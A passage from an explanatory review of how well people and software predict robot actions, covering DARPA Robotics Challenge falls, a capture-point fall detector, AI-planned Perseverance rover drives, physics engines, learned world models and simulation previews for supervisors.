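The same misjudgement could also do little harm to one team and ruin another's run, depending on the robot. Robots that could stand without actively balancing, usually on wheels or tracks, fell in 2.4% of attempts at getting around, while robots that had to balance fell in 10.3%. In tasks done with the hands, the stable robots never fell in 63 attempts, and the others fell in 6.7% of 119. A fall took ten minutes out of the team's hour and could end the run. A supervisor who lets the robot lean too hard on a door handle will therefore seem much more skilful if the robot has tracks.

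### Errors without a total

All six of the best teams had a major operator error, but this is weak evidence of how often operators were wrong. If each team made 200 decisions per run over two runs, and 1% of those decisions caused serious trouble, a team would have about a 2% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of getting through both runs without trouble. Even at that error rate, all six teams would have at least one serious error about 90% of the time.

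The figure of 200 is invented, and the true number may be much higher or lower. Without the true number, nobody can compare these operators with the laboratory participants, who handled at least 90% of a robot arm's placements correctly.

Before the event, Boston Engineering and its colleagues asked teams to predict how many of the eight possible points they would win. The teams had spent months with their robots, and their predictions were within one point 45% of the time. Random guessing would have been that close 31% of the time, and a model built from the researchers' findings at the 2013 trials was that close 71% of the time. The published summary doesn't show whether the teams guessed too high or too low. A final score also depends on batteries, radio links and luck, so these results are weak evidence about whether the same people could foresee the result of a single reach of the robot's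 arm.

### A robot that froze before it fell

Many robots at the finals pushed themselves over and had no way to detect it. A robot that leans on a tool or catches its shoulder on a door frame creates a force that an operator can't feel and may not see on a screen. WPI-CMU wrote software that estimated this force and stopped the robot before it fell.

The software treats the robot as a single mass balanced above its feet. Let *c* be the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* its horizontal speed, *z* its height, *m* the robot's mass and *g* the acceleration of gravity. A standard quantity in robotics, the capture point, estimates where the robot would have to press on the ground to bring itself to rest:

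capture point = *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*)

A steady horizontal push *F* has the same effect as moving the centre of mass sideways by *Fz*/(*mg*). Adding this gives the corrected capture point:

corrected capture point = *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + *Fz*/(*mg*)

If that point lies beyond the edge of the feet and the push continues, the robot can't avoid falling by shifting its weight. It has to take a step or remove the push.

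Suppose a jammed drill pushes a 150 kg robot backwards with a force of 150 N. The robot's centre of mass is 1 m above the ground and already drifting back at 0.1 m/s. The drift moves the corrected capture point back about 3 cm and the push moves it about 10 cm, which puts it about 13 cm behind the centre of mass. If the robot's heels are only 12 cm behind the centre of mass, the robot will fall, even though it still looks upright. A warning based on the centre of mass alone therefore comes too late. The team also rejected the centre of pressure, the average position of the pressure under the feet, because it was noisy and raised too many false alarms.

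For work with the arms, the software marked out a safe region smaller than the area covered by the feet. When the corrected capture point left that region, the software cancelled all arm movements and froze the robot in its current pose while the balance control kept running. Freezing helps because the robot's own movements are usually what push it off balance, but it would do much less against a strong wind.

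The software used similar signals while the robot walked. In a rehearsal, the robot was stepping sideways through a door when the cage around its head caught on the frame. The software detected the unexpected sideways force, kept both feet on the ground and stopped the robot, and the operator freed it. On the second day of the finals, the robot's right forearm broke as it began to cut the wall. The loose forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software again froze the robot, and the operator brought it back to a safe posture.

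Atkeson and colleagues report that the detector prevented two falls at the finals. Their team was the only one to try every task on both days without a fall or physical help from people, and it scored 14 of 16 points. Anyone who wanted to copy the detector would also want to know how many needless stops it causes, which the two prevented falls don't show.

The operators caught another error themselves. On the first day, the robot put its left foot down across two cinder blocks instead of on one. They quickly noticed, stopped the robot and worked out a way to recover. A camera on the robot's knee showed how the foot had landed, and each step took about four seconds, so they had time to react. Nobody had to foresee the drill accident or the bad step. The team had built a slow robot that could stop safely, so it was enough to detect a failure once it happened.

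### Why the team doubted more simulation tests

IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, even though they had tested extensively in simulation and with real robots on copies of the course. Atkeson and colleagues do not believe more simulation tests would have made a substantial difference.

They reason that a model leaves out much of what goes wrong. Even with simple robots made of rigid parts, they had found that friction changed with leaking oil and dirt, motors behaved differently when hot, feet slipped, and links bent. A simulator can show the effect of an oil leak only if someone has included the leak in the model. WPI-CMU also had to change settings that had been stable on its own copy of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

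This is the judgement of experienced engineers, who didn't test it. The bugs had also escaped tests on real robots, so the argument applies to those tests as well as to simulators. The authors still think more time on the real robot and their copy of the course would have helped.

They were also talking about finding bugs before the event, not about showing an operator a planned movement during it. Many operators could watch a virtual robot make a move, from several angles, before the real one did. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* describes an approach in which the operator could step in if a simulation suggested the robot would get into trouble.

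Boston Engineering found that highly trained teams that simulated moves before executing them were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't. Among teams it rated highly for technique, those that simulated moves first also completed more tasks, but they had more incidents, perhaps because they got further along the course and had more chances to fail. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use simulation, so the teams that built simulations may simply have been better.

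### Driving where nobody can step in

The people who drive Mars rovers can't rely on stopping a rover in time. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers normally study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart.

When Perseverance made the drives described below, a signal took about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. On one drive, the rover covered 246 m in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 m a minute. If it had immediately sent a picture of a slipping wheel and someone on Earth had instantly replied with an order to stop, the rover would have driven about another 65 m before the order arrived.

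The rover's AutoNav system steers round obstacles between waypoints on its own, but it can use only what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead. Much as with WPI-CMU, people judge the route as a whole, and software on the robot handles what they would see too late.

In 2009, the earlier rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Its drivers didn't foresee this, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether they overlooked a visible warning or there was none.

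People and terrain models can both miss soft ground. A height map gives the slope of the ground, and a photograph shows its colour and texture, but neither measures how much weight the soil will bear. A thin crust over loose sand can look like firm ground, and a simulated rover would roll across it unless someone had given that patch the right strength. If a driver and a simulator both work from the same pictures, their agreement is weaker evidence that the route is safe than it seems, because both will miss a soft patch that the pictures don't show.

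### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by AI. NASA JPL calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Its engineers worked with Anthropic and used its Claude models. Claude analysed high-resolution orbital images and data on terrain slope, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

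*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail, but it was published by Anthropic, which sells Claude and has an interest in the drives looking impressive. By the company's account, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

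Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables (data the rover reports about itself). NASA says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check that modelled the rover's expected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

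Both descriptions may be right, but they support different conclusions. A plan can be fully compatible with the flight software and still lead into soft sand. The figure of half a million counts things checked. It doesn't measure how well the twin represents the ground, which matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on the twin.

The human reviewers then made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly than orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

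Claude had not seen those ground-level pictures, according to Anthropic. This seems to conflict with NASA's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, though perhaps NASA meant the imagery used for the first sketch of a route. If Anthropic is right, the reviewers improved the plan because they had evidence the planner lacked, not necessarily because they were better at predicting what the wheels would do.

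NASA JPL published an image of the 10 December drive with the AI's planned route in magenta and the rover's actual route in orange. It gives no distance between the two lines and no reason for any difference. Anthropic says the rover successfully followed the planned path. The drivers' edits or AutoNav, which chooses its own way around obstacles, could have moved the actual route away from the AI's. How closely the lines match therefore does not establish whether anyone predicted wrongly or whether the AI understood the soil.

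Two successful drives are also too few to estimate how often such drives would fail. Because people reviewed and edited the routes, the results can't show how Claude's unedited plans would have done, or whether the edits prevented any problems. To find out, NASA would have to record what the drivers expected at each difficult point and compare it with what the wheels did.

Anthropic also reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes, which would let them do more drives. Whether that makes driving safer depends partly on whether they keep spending the same time on review. Drivers who receive a finished route have to deliberately examine every ripple that they would already have studied closely if they had planned the route by hand.

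### A dance beside a dinner table

Early in 2026, a humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table while dancing for customers. It is the only humanoid accident of that year with a published explanation that involves people misjudging space, though there is also a competing explanation.

In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Haidilao said that the robot had been moved closer to a table at a guest's request, that this was not its usual setting, and that the limited space had affected its movement. If so, whoever agreed to the move did not foresee where the robot's arms would go. But an employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance, according to Ngo (2026) in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*. In that case, the cause would be a slip rather than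 a failure to foresee the consequences.

The two accounts are compatible, because a gap beside a table can be wide enough for a gentle routine but too narrow for an energetic one. Whoever placed the robot may have judged the space correctly for the dance they expected. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that the person who filmed the scene also thought the robot was too close to the table, and adds that a software glitch remained possible. The company's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody has reported how often staff had moved the robot near a table before and judged the space correctly.

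## How accurately do automated simulators predict a robot's actions?

Software can also predict what a plan will do. A physics engine uses objects' measured properties to calculate how they will move. A learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings, generates a video of what will probably happen. Other programs estimate only whether the plan will succeed, without predicting the motion. The best of these tools are good at predicting a robot's average success rate, but much less reliable at predicting whether a particular plan will fail, which is what the supervisor needs to know.

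### What a physics engine calculates

The block-tower program imitated people by adding noise to a standard physics engine. Robot engineers use the same kind of software and try to give it accurate measurements. The engine divides time into short steps and repeats five operations in each one:

1. It reads the state, which is the position, orientation, velocity and spin of every object.
2. It adds up the known forces, such as gravity and the pull of the robot's motors.
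3. It checks which objects touch or overlap.
4. It works out the forces at each contact. The normal force pushes straight out from the surface and stops objects from sinking into each other, and friction acts along the surface to resist sliding.
5. It uses the total force on each object to update its velocity, then uses the velocity to update its position.

Most engines use a simple friction law:

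friction force ≤ friction coefficient × normal force

The normal force on a full 1.5 kg jug on a smooth, level tray is 14.7 newtons (N). With a friction coefficient of 0.3, friction can supply at most 4.4 N. The jug therefore starts to slide at an acceleration of 2.9 m/s², which is that maximum force divided by the jug's mass.

The last operation uses two formulas:

new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × time step

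new position = old position + new velocity × time step

These simulators treat velocity as constant within each step, which is slightly wrong. With steps of 10 milliseconds, a simulated jug falling from a 90 cm table ends up about 2 cm too low by the time it should reach the floor. With steps of 1 millisecond, the error is about 2 mm. Long steps can also miss a collision. A coin that has fallen 90 cm moves 4.2 cm in 10 milliseconds, so in the simulation it could jump from one side of a thin shelf to the other without overlapping it. Engineers can fix both problems with shorter steps or extra checks, though both require more computing.

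Other errors remain however short the time steps are. Many engines build objects from simple shapes without hollows, so a crude model may fill in the opening of the jug's handle, much as people seem to. Many also treat objects as perfectly rigid. For a rigid table on four legs, the laws of motion allow many ways to divide the weight among the legs, and the engine has to use one. A real table bends slightly, which determines how much weight each leg carries. The difference rarely matters for a table at rest, but it can determine which corner of a tray slips first.

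Friction may be the hardest input to get right. In the earlier example, the jug slides a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) when its tray hits the shelf's lip, where *v* is the jug's speed and *μ* the friction coefficient. At 1 m/s and a coefficient of 0.3, it slides 17 cm and stays on a tray with 20 cm free in front of it. But a damp patch could lower the real coefficient to 0.25, and the jug would then need slightly more than 20 cm and go over the edge.

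An engine can handle such uncertainty by running the plan many times with different coefficients. If the estimate of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.05, the jug goes over the edge in about 18% of runs, even though it stays on in a single run with the best estimate. A computer can do thousands of runs, far more than the handful people seem to manage. But the accuracy of the 18% figure depends on the standard deviation of 0.05, which is a guess.

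A simple model of the tray plan would also treat the full jug as one solid object. Because the model contains no water, the simulated jug could arrive upright with no sign that the real one would spill. Physics engines can simulate liquids as particles, but someone has to foresee that the water matters and include it in the model.

### From a simulated motion to a verdict

A physics engine simulates motion, but someone has to decide which motions count as failures. Fromm and Birk (2016), in *Physics-Based Damage-Aware Manipulation Strategy Planning Using Scene Dynamics Anticipation*, did this for robots that unload containers and restock shelves. Their program copies the scene into a simulation, where a virtual robot grasps one object, pulls it out and lets go. The program then measures how much the other objects moved.

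For one of their measures, the program wraps one surface, as tight as possible and without hollows, around all the positions an object passed through. It then divides the volume inside by the volume inside the same kind of surface around the object at its starting position. An object that stays still scores 1, and a box that slides by its own width scores 2. Engineers can give extra weight to drops, or to tilting if the object holds a liquid.

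For unloading a container, Fromm and Birk set the limit at 2.0 because it gave satisfactory results. They note that a limit close to 1 would reject every plan, since simulated objects can jitter slightly without any real cause. But a generous limit lets some problems through. For example, a box that slides half its width and stops at the very edge of a shelf scores only 1.5, so it passes.

The method also assumes that the robot has correctly recognised and located every object. If the robot's camera misses a glass, the simulation will leave it out and so can't predict that the robot will knock it over.

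### Engines against real objects

The simulation gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real robot does. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2022) measured part of it in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*. They compared three popular engines, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, with recordings of a cube tossed onto a table, after first using the recordings to find the best contact settings for each engine. The engines reproduced impacts with little bounce well but failed on bouncy ones. The engines also captured the overall motion of Cassie, a two-legged robot, as it landed from a jump, although many small differences between the real robot and its model limited their accuracy.

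This is encouraging for plans in which objects stay where they land, but less so for plans in which they bounce, as a dropped steel spoon does. The engines also had an advantage because the researchers had tuned them to recordings of the same objects. A supervisor's simulator usually lacks this advantage, since nobody has such recordings for every object in a kitchen.

Yu and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, used an industrial robot to push objects across flat surfaces along precisely controlled paths. When the robot repeated an identical push, the object did not always end up in the same place. Even a perfectly tuned simulator must be wrong about some of those pushes if it gives the same answer every time. At best, a simulator can predict how widely the results will spread.

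### Why three collisions can be too many

People and computers both fail to predict some outcomes because collisions magnify small errors. If each collision multiplies an error in direction by ten, an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees in a ball's starting direction grows to 1 degree after one collision, 10 degrees after two and 100 degrees after three, when the ball could be moving in almost any direction.

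A factor of ten is realistic for round objects. Take a small ball that travels a distance *L* and hits a fixed round post of radius *R* almost head-on. A small error in its direction grows by this factor:

1 + 2*L*/*R*

The error grows because the ball hits the post slightly off-centre, where the surface faces a different way. If the post has a radius of 5 cm and the ball has travelled 22.5 cm, the bounce multiplies the error by ten. A flat wall faces the same way everywhere, so it leaves the error unchanged. A ball that bounces between flat walls stays predictable for much longer than one that bounces among bottles.

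Measuring the starting direction ten times as precisely lets a physics engine predict only one more collision, and a faster computer doesn't extend its predictions. The engine's predictions become inaccurate before long, but people's do so sooner, because the motion they imagine seems to pick up random error at every bounce.

Despite this uncertainty, a simulator can reliably predict the result the supervisor cares about even when its prediction of an object's path is useless, as with the jug lowered into a deep crate.

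### Testing robot policies in simulation

Engineers often use simulators to estimate a learned policy's success rate. Measuring it on real robots takes hundreds of supervised runs, and someone has to put the objects back after each one.

SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes from 2024, was an early attempt to answer this question for policies that work from camera images. Such a policy may behave differently if a simulated kitchen looks wrong, even when the physics is right. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways SIMPLER deals with this. One places photographs of the real background behind the scene and adjusts object textures to match real ones. The other tests the policy under many combinations of lighting, appearance and layout.

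The two methods can give very different answers. These are the success rates for opening and closing drawers with a simulated Google robot, from the comparison by Yang and colleagues:

| Policy | Scene matched to the real one | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| FPC-VLA | 76.4% | 30.7% |
| RT-1 | 73.0% | 32.3% |
| CogACT | 71.8% | 28.3% |
| OpenVLA | 63.0% | 28.8% |
| ThinkAct | 50.0% | 47.6% |

ThinkAct is the worst of these five policies in the matched scene and the best in the varied ones. The lower scores are not necessarily simulator errors, since a policy that fails when the lighting changes may have a real weakness. But an engineer who wants to know which policy will open the most drawers in a particular kitchen could pick the wrong one by relying on scores from the wrong set of scenes.

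### Replacing the physics engine with a learned model

Several newer systems generate the test scenes with a learned world model. They include Ctrl-World (2025), which generates three camera views, and SC3-Eval (2026). *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the latest, HF-WM. Given a starting picture and the robot's commands, HF-WM generates a video of what follows, building each part on the one before.

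Such a model doesn't require anyone to measure a jug's mass or friction, and it can generate cloth and liquids as easily as blocks. But nothing forces it to obey the laws of physics. Early in HF-WM's training, the generated cup sometimes stayed in the air after the gripper received a command to reopen. Tu and colleagues reduced such errors with extra training. They altered the commands from successful recordings, had the model generate several videos for each altered command, and rewarded the videos that followed the command and looked physically plausible.

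The researchers also found that describing the task in words made the predictions worse, because the video could follow the description instead of the commands. They therefore gave the model the same generic sentence for every robot task. Similarly, if a supervisor types "put the jug safely on the shelf" into a world model, the video may show the jug being placed safely even if the plan would fail.

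To test HF-WM, Tu and colleagues used results from RoboArena, a project that compares policies on real robots. They took six policies with 90 sessions each and generated a video for every session. GPT-5 then judged whether each video showed a success. The predicted success rates of the six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, and the average error was 2.41 percentage points.

The model also ranked the policies almost perfectly. The published rank statistics imply that it put 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order and reversed none. The other two pairs were ties, either in reality or in the prediction. With only six policies, though, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.84 by the usual formula, which would still be good enough to separate strong policies from weak ones.

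### Why a good average can hide wrong verdicts

Ranking policies by average success is easier than predicting whether a particular plan will fail in a particular room, because errors on individual plans can cancel out in an average. But a supervisor has to act on each prediction separately.

Let *b* be the base rate of failure, *m* the share of failing plans that the simulator passes, and *u* the share of sound plans that it rejects. The success rate it predicts is:

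predicted success rate = (1 − *b*) × (1 − *u*) + *b* × *m*

Suppose a policy succeeds in 36 of 90 sessions. The simulator wrongly predicts success for 12 of the 54 failures and failure for 12 of the 36 successes. It predicts 36 successes in total, so its predicted success rate is exactly right. But 24 of its 90 predictions are wrong, and a third of the sessions it predicts will succeed end in failure.

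A weighted coin makes the point more starkly. If someone tossed a coin for each session, weighted to match that policy's real success rate, the predicted rate over 90 sessions would typically be off by three or four points. This is not much worse than HF-WM's 2.41, although the coin knows nothing about any particular session. (It does need to know the real success rate in advance, which is the thing HF-WM was trying to predict.)

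HF-WM's verdicts probably carry some information about individual sessions, since HF-WM starts from a picture of the scene and the actual commands. But Tu and colleagues do not report how many of its 540 verdicts were right. They give examples from two tasks, with disagreements marked in red, and these are too few to estimate its rates of misses and false alarms.

Another test of HF-WM comes closer to a decision about a single plan. In simulated household tasks, a policy proposed four possible next movements, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and another program picked the most promising. This raised the policy's success rate only from 27.8% to 30.0%, even though HF-WM's ranking of policies was nearly perfect. The gain may be small because the four movements were often alike or because the program that picked between them made mistakes, so it doesn't directly measure HF-WM's accuracy.

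### Generated successes after real failures

Learned world models often show an action succeeding when it actually fails. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this with a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They adapted the world model Ctrl-World to their laboratory using only recordings of successful attempts. They then altered the successful movements, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the cup early, and ran the altered versions on the arm.

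By a mathematical measure of how much two images differ, the model's predictions for 65 of 71 real failures were closer to the recording of a success than to the recording of the failure. This figure probably overstates the problem. In a separate set of 15 failing movements, the same measure counted 13 predictions as successes, but when three volunteers watched the generated videos without knowing the real outcomes, the majority saw a success in 8. A supervisor who trusted the videos would still have approved more than half of these failing movements.

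Other released models had the same weakness in simulated tasks. Cosmos Policy, for example, scores each action from 0 to 1 for how well it should turn out. On one set of tasks, it scored failing actions almost as highly as successful ones.

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason this could happen. Let *x* be the situation, *a* the action, and *f*(*x*, *a*) a program's prediction of success. Suppose the training recordings contain only one action, *π*(*x*), for each situation. Then a second program, *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *π*(*x*)), fits the recordings equally well but ignores the action. A program trained this way can therefore learn that tasks in tidy kitchens usually succeed without learning what happens if the gripper opens too soon.

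Recordings in which two actions start from the same situation, one succeeding and one failing, make it costly to ignore the action. A program that ignores it has to give both the same probability of success, *p*. Under a standard scoring rule, its penalty for the pair is:

−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*) ≥ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

The penalty is smallest when *p* is one half, which is no better than a guess. A program that takes the action into account can bring the penalty close to zero. The argument shows what the data allow a program to learn, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove real networks ignore actions for this reason.

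### Repairing the bias

The proposed fix, CureWM, alters successful demonstrations at several levels of severity, for example by tilting the wrist slightly or badly. A robot or a physics simulator then carries out each altered version, and the model trains on the results, including the altered movements that still succeeded.

After the repair, the volunteers judged none of the 15 videos of failing movements to show a success. They recognised all five successful movements, up from three of five before the repair. With only 15 failing movements, the true rate of false successes could still be nearly 20%.

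A larger test in simulation shows that the repair has a downside. The test used 484 failing and 1,196 successful action sequences from the LIBERO-Goal task set and counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The comparison model had the same amount of extra training, but on ordinary data.

| | Ordinary training | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failing plans passed (misses) | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Sound plans rejected (false alarms) | 31.0% | 38.0% |
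| Chance that a sound plan outscores a failing one | 49.5% | 74.3% |

Before the repair, the model distinguished good plans from bad ones no better than chance. Afterwards it did better, but it rejected more than a third of the good plans. The table shows the best result from four separately trained versions, whose miss rates ranged from 30% to 43%.

A low rate of misses can be misleading on its own. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, the repaired model passed only 2.5% of failing plans, but it also rejected 99.4% of sound ones, so it was predicting failure nearly every time. It had predicted failure just as often on these tasks before the repair.

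The type of failure used for training also mattered. In a matched comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered demonstrations that failed and another on 140 failures that a robot policy produced by itself. On average, the first model scored successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones, while the second scored them only 0.014 higher. This fits the argument about paired actions, but the two sets also contained different kinds of failures, so pairing may not fully explain the difference.

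The repair doesn't reliably improve predictions on new problems. When the researchers repaired a model on the cup task and then adapted it to picking up small cubes, its predictions for failing movements did not improve. In the LIBERO-Goal test, the repaired model became much better at recognising a weak grip, but it rejected 68% of sound movements with a tilted wrist, up from 35%. That would be a problem with the jug, because every plan that involves carrying it requires some tilt.

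For the real arm, automatic failure detection also needed a recording of the same task succeeding, so that the computer could measure how far the prediction differed from it. A supervisor deciding on a new plan has no such recording. They can watch the generated video instead, but the verdict then depends on human judgement again.

### Programs that predict only success or failure

A program can also learn to predict whether a plan will succeed without simulating its outcome. *Pre-Manipulation Alignment Prediction with Parallel Deep State-Space and Transformer Models* (Kambara and Sugiura, 2025) describes one trained on recordings of a robot handling everyday objects. The program receives the instruction, one picture taken before the robot moves, and the path of the robot's hand, including when the gripper opens and closes. It then estimates whether the robot will carry out the instruction.

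On 1,000 test cases, half of them failures, the program was right about 80.1% of the time on average over five training runs. GPT-4o was right 69.4% of the time when given two examples, and Qwen2-VL 52.1% of the time with no examples. Both general models date from 2024 and were given the path only as a line drawn on the picture, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer models could do with more information.

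In the run for which Kambara and Sugiura give full counts, their program passed 117 of the 500 failures and rejected 79 of the 500 successes. To compare this with CureWM, suppose each program reviews 1,000 plans of which 5% would fail, and that its error rates stay the same:

| Of 1,000 plans, 50 of which would fail | World model before repair | World model after repair | Kambara and Sugiura |
|---|---|---|---|
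| Failing plans caught | 10 | 35 | 38 |
| Sound plans rejected | 295 | 361 | 150 |
| Share of passed plans that fail | 5.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

With no check at all, 5% of the plans let through would fail, and the unrepaired world model does slightly worse than that. The two methods had different tasks, so the last column doesn't prove the direct method is better. Even in that column, the program rejects about four sound plans for every bad one it catches.

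The 80% figure also covers more than physical foresight, because a plan counted as a failure if the robot moved the wrong object or put the right object in the wrong place. When Kambara and Sugiura examined 100 of their program's mistakes, 92 came from misidentifying the object or misunderstanding the action or location in the instruction. In one correctly predicted failure, a can slipped because of a poor grip, but they don't report a separate accuracy for slips and falls.

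The paths in the test may also have made prediction easier, because they were recordings of the robot's hand movements rather than plans written in advance. If the robot paused or changed course when something went wrong, the recorded path could have contained a clue to the outcome that a supervisor's plan would not contain.

Yang and colleagues built a checking program, which they call a supervisor, into the robot. Whenever the gripper is about to open or close, the program checks the camera image and outputs yes or no. If the output is no, it also suggests a correction, such as "move up" or "rotate clockwise". Across four tasks, two simulated and two on real robots, the average success rate was 74.4% without the program and 82.1% with it.

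Most of the benefit seems to come from the program's corrections. When the program could only approve or reject an action, the success rate was 75.4%, only one percentage point higher than with no program. After a rejection, the robot's own policy has to try again, and it may repeat the mistake.

The program also helped when the researchers randomly disturbed the robot's movements, though less than they suggest. They report that disturbance lowered the success rate by 31.3% without the program and 16% with it, but they measured both drops from the undisturbed score of the robot with the program. Measured from its own undisturbed score, the robot without the program lost 23.6 points, compared with 16 for the robot with it.

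These success rates don't show how often the program's answers were right. Most of its training examples came from successful demonstrations, which taught it how far the hand still had to move before the gripper closed or opened. That teaches it to recognise a gripper in the wrong place, but not an object that is too slippery to hold. It also runs checks only at the points where the gripper closes or opens. In the tray plan, it would check the grip on the tray's edge and the release, but not the moment in between when the tray reaches the lip of the shelf.

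## Does showing supervisors a simulation improve their predictions?

Supervisors usually see a simulation as a video of the planned actions, or as a virtual arm drawn in the positions the real one will pass through, rather than as numbers. Two experiments have tested whether such a display helps people predict if a plan will work. Both found a benefit, but only for faults that are easy to draw, such as a step the robot can't carry out or an arm that would hit a block, and neither tested slips or spills.

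### From a robot's map to a simulated room

Building a simulation of one particular kitchen by hand takes too long to be worthwhile for most plans. PerceptTwin, the system by Gauthier and colleagues, builds one automatically from the robot's own map. For each object, the map holds a description in words, pictures cut from the camera images, and a cloud of measured points on the object's surface. The system then works in four steps:

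1. **Find a shape.** It either searches a library for a similar 3D model or generates a new one from the pictures.
2. **Place it.** It moves, turns and scales the model to fit the measured points. It assumes that the object stands level, and keeps its proportions.
3. **List its uses.** A language model picks the skills that apply to the object from a fixed list, such as picking up, opening or slicing.
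4. **Run the plan.** The program checks each skill's preconditions, such as a free hand. If one doesn't hold, the plan stops and an error message can appear.

For a scene of about 30 objects, the library method took about five minutes on an ordinary workstation. Generating the models took about an hour and needed a powerful graphics card.

The preconditions include no weights, forces or friction coefficients. For the tray plan, PerceptTwin would confirm that the robot has a free hand and is near the tray, but a supervisor could probably see that already.

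### Five plans and 93 people

In the user study, 93 people predicted whether plans would succeed. They saw either a video of the simulated plan or, as a baseline, a video of the map's point cloud from several angles. Both groups of videos came with a picture of the scene. The paper describes five plans:

| Scene | What happens in the plan | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Every step runs and the tower ends up right | Success |
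| Blocks | Every step runs but the tower ends up wrong | Failure |
| Blocks | The one-armed robot picks up all the blocks before putting any down | Failure |
| Cones | The robot tries to put a cone on a dumpster that is too tall for it | Failure |
| Kitchen | The robot picks up a mug, then tries to open the fridge | Failure |

The simulation significantly improved accuracy on the last three plans, in which a step could not run. Accuracy also rose on the first two, but not significantly. With only two such plans, a modest gain could easily fail to reach significance.

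The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper reports that accuracy rose by "up to 18%" for plans with an impossible step, while the project page by Gauthier and colleagues gives "up to 8%". Neither specifies whether these are percentage points. The paper uses the percent sign for points when it reports how much AI planners improved, so 18 points is the most natural reading, and the 8 may be a typo. Both figures could also describe the same result, because a rise of 8 points from a baseline of about 44% is a relative increase of 18%.

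The kitchen plan shows how a simulation might help. People who read the steps as human actions may overlook that a one-armed robot has to open the fridge before it fetches the mug. In the simulated video, the robot reaches the fridge with its only hand full, so it can't open the door.

The video could also display an error message, which is why the researchers expected a large benefit. Some of the gain therefore came from reading the message rather than from foreseeing what would happen. To find out how much, a study would have to show some people only the message and others the video without it. If the message alone worked as well, a simple program that checks the list of steps could give supervisors the same help without an hour's wait for 3D models.

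The video may also have improved accuracy by making people more suspicious. All three plans with an impossible step failed, and so did one of the other two. Answering "failure" more often would therefore raise accuracy on the plans with impossible steps and leave it about the same on the others, which is close to what the study found. The error messages are a likelier explanation, but the study included only one sound plan, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

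### The same feedback for AI planners

Gauthier and colleagues also gave the simulator's feedback, as text, to language models that write plans. If a step could not run, the model received the error message. If every step ran, a separate copy of GPT-5, called the judge, compared the scene's state before and after the plan and labeled the result correct, incorrect or unsafe, with a reason. The model could revise its plan over up to five rounds.

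The success rates below cover five tasks with five attempts each. The counts follow from the percentages.

| Planner | First plan | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% (6 of 25) | 88% (22 of 25) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% (2 of 25) | 48% (12 of 25) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% (0 of 25) | 12% (3 of 25) |

The average gain is 39 percentage points. The hardest task, slicing two vegetables and putting them in a cooler, takes at least 17 steps. GPT-5 always failed it at first but succeeded in four of five attempts after feedback. When asked to put a pepper in the cooler, the planners often made much the same mistake as people did with the mug and the fridge. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this habit from human writing.

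The results don't show that the simulation helps AI planners twice as much as it helps people, because the planners received reasons in words and could try again, while the people had to make a single prediction from a video. Supervisors might also do better with a short written account of what changed, such as "the pepper is on top of the cooler, not inside it", though the study didn't test this. A written account could help most when every step runs but the result is wrong, since the video didn't significantly improve predictions in those cases.

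All of these successes were in simulation. The planners revised their plans to pass the simulator's and the judge's checks, and the researchers then scored the plans by the state of the same simulated scene. The results don't show how many of the 22 successful GPT-5 plans would have worked on a real robot.

The judge also made some mistakes. In one block task, it twice rejected a tower for not being inside a box, which nobody had asked for. A supervisor needs to see the reason for an "incorrect" verdict to catch errors like this one.

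### Seeing the arm before it moves

Mixed reality draws virtual objects over a person's view of the real room. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) used it to preview a robot arm's motion. They asked 32 participants whether the arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. The participants judged the same 14 motions in three ways, and half the motions led to a collision.

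In one condition, participants watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. In the other two, the real arm stayed still and a trail of virtual arms showed where it would go. Participants saw the trail either on a monitor, with a scan of the blocks, or in a headset, over the real blocks.

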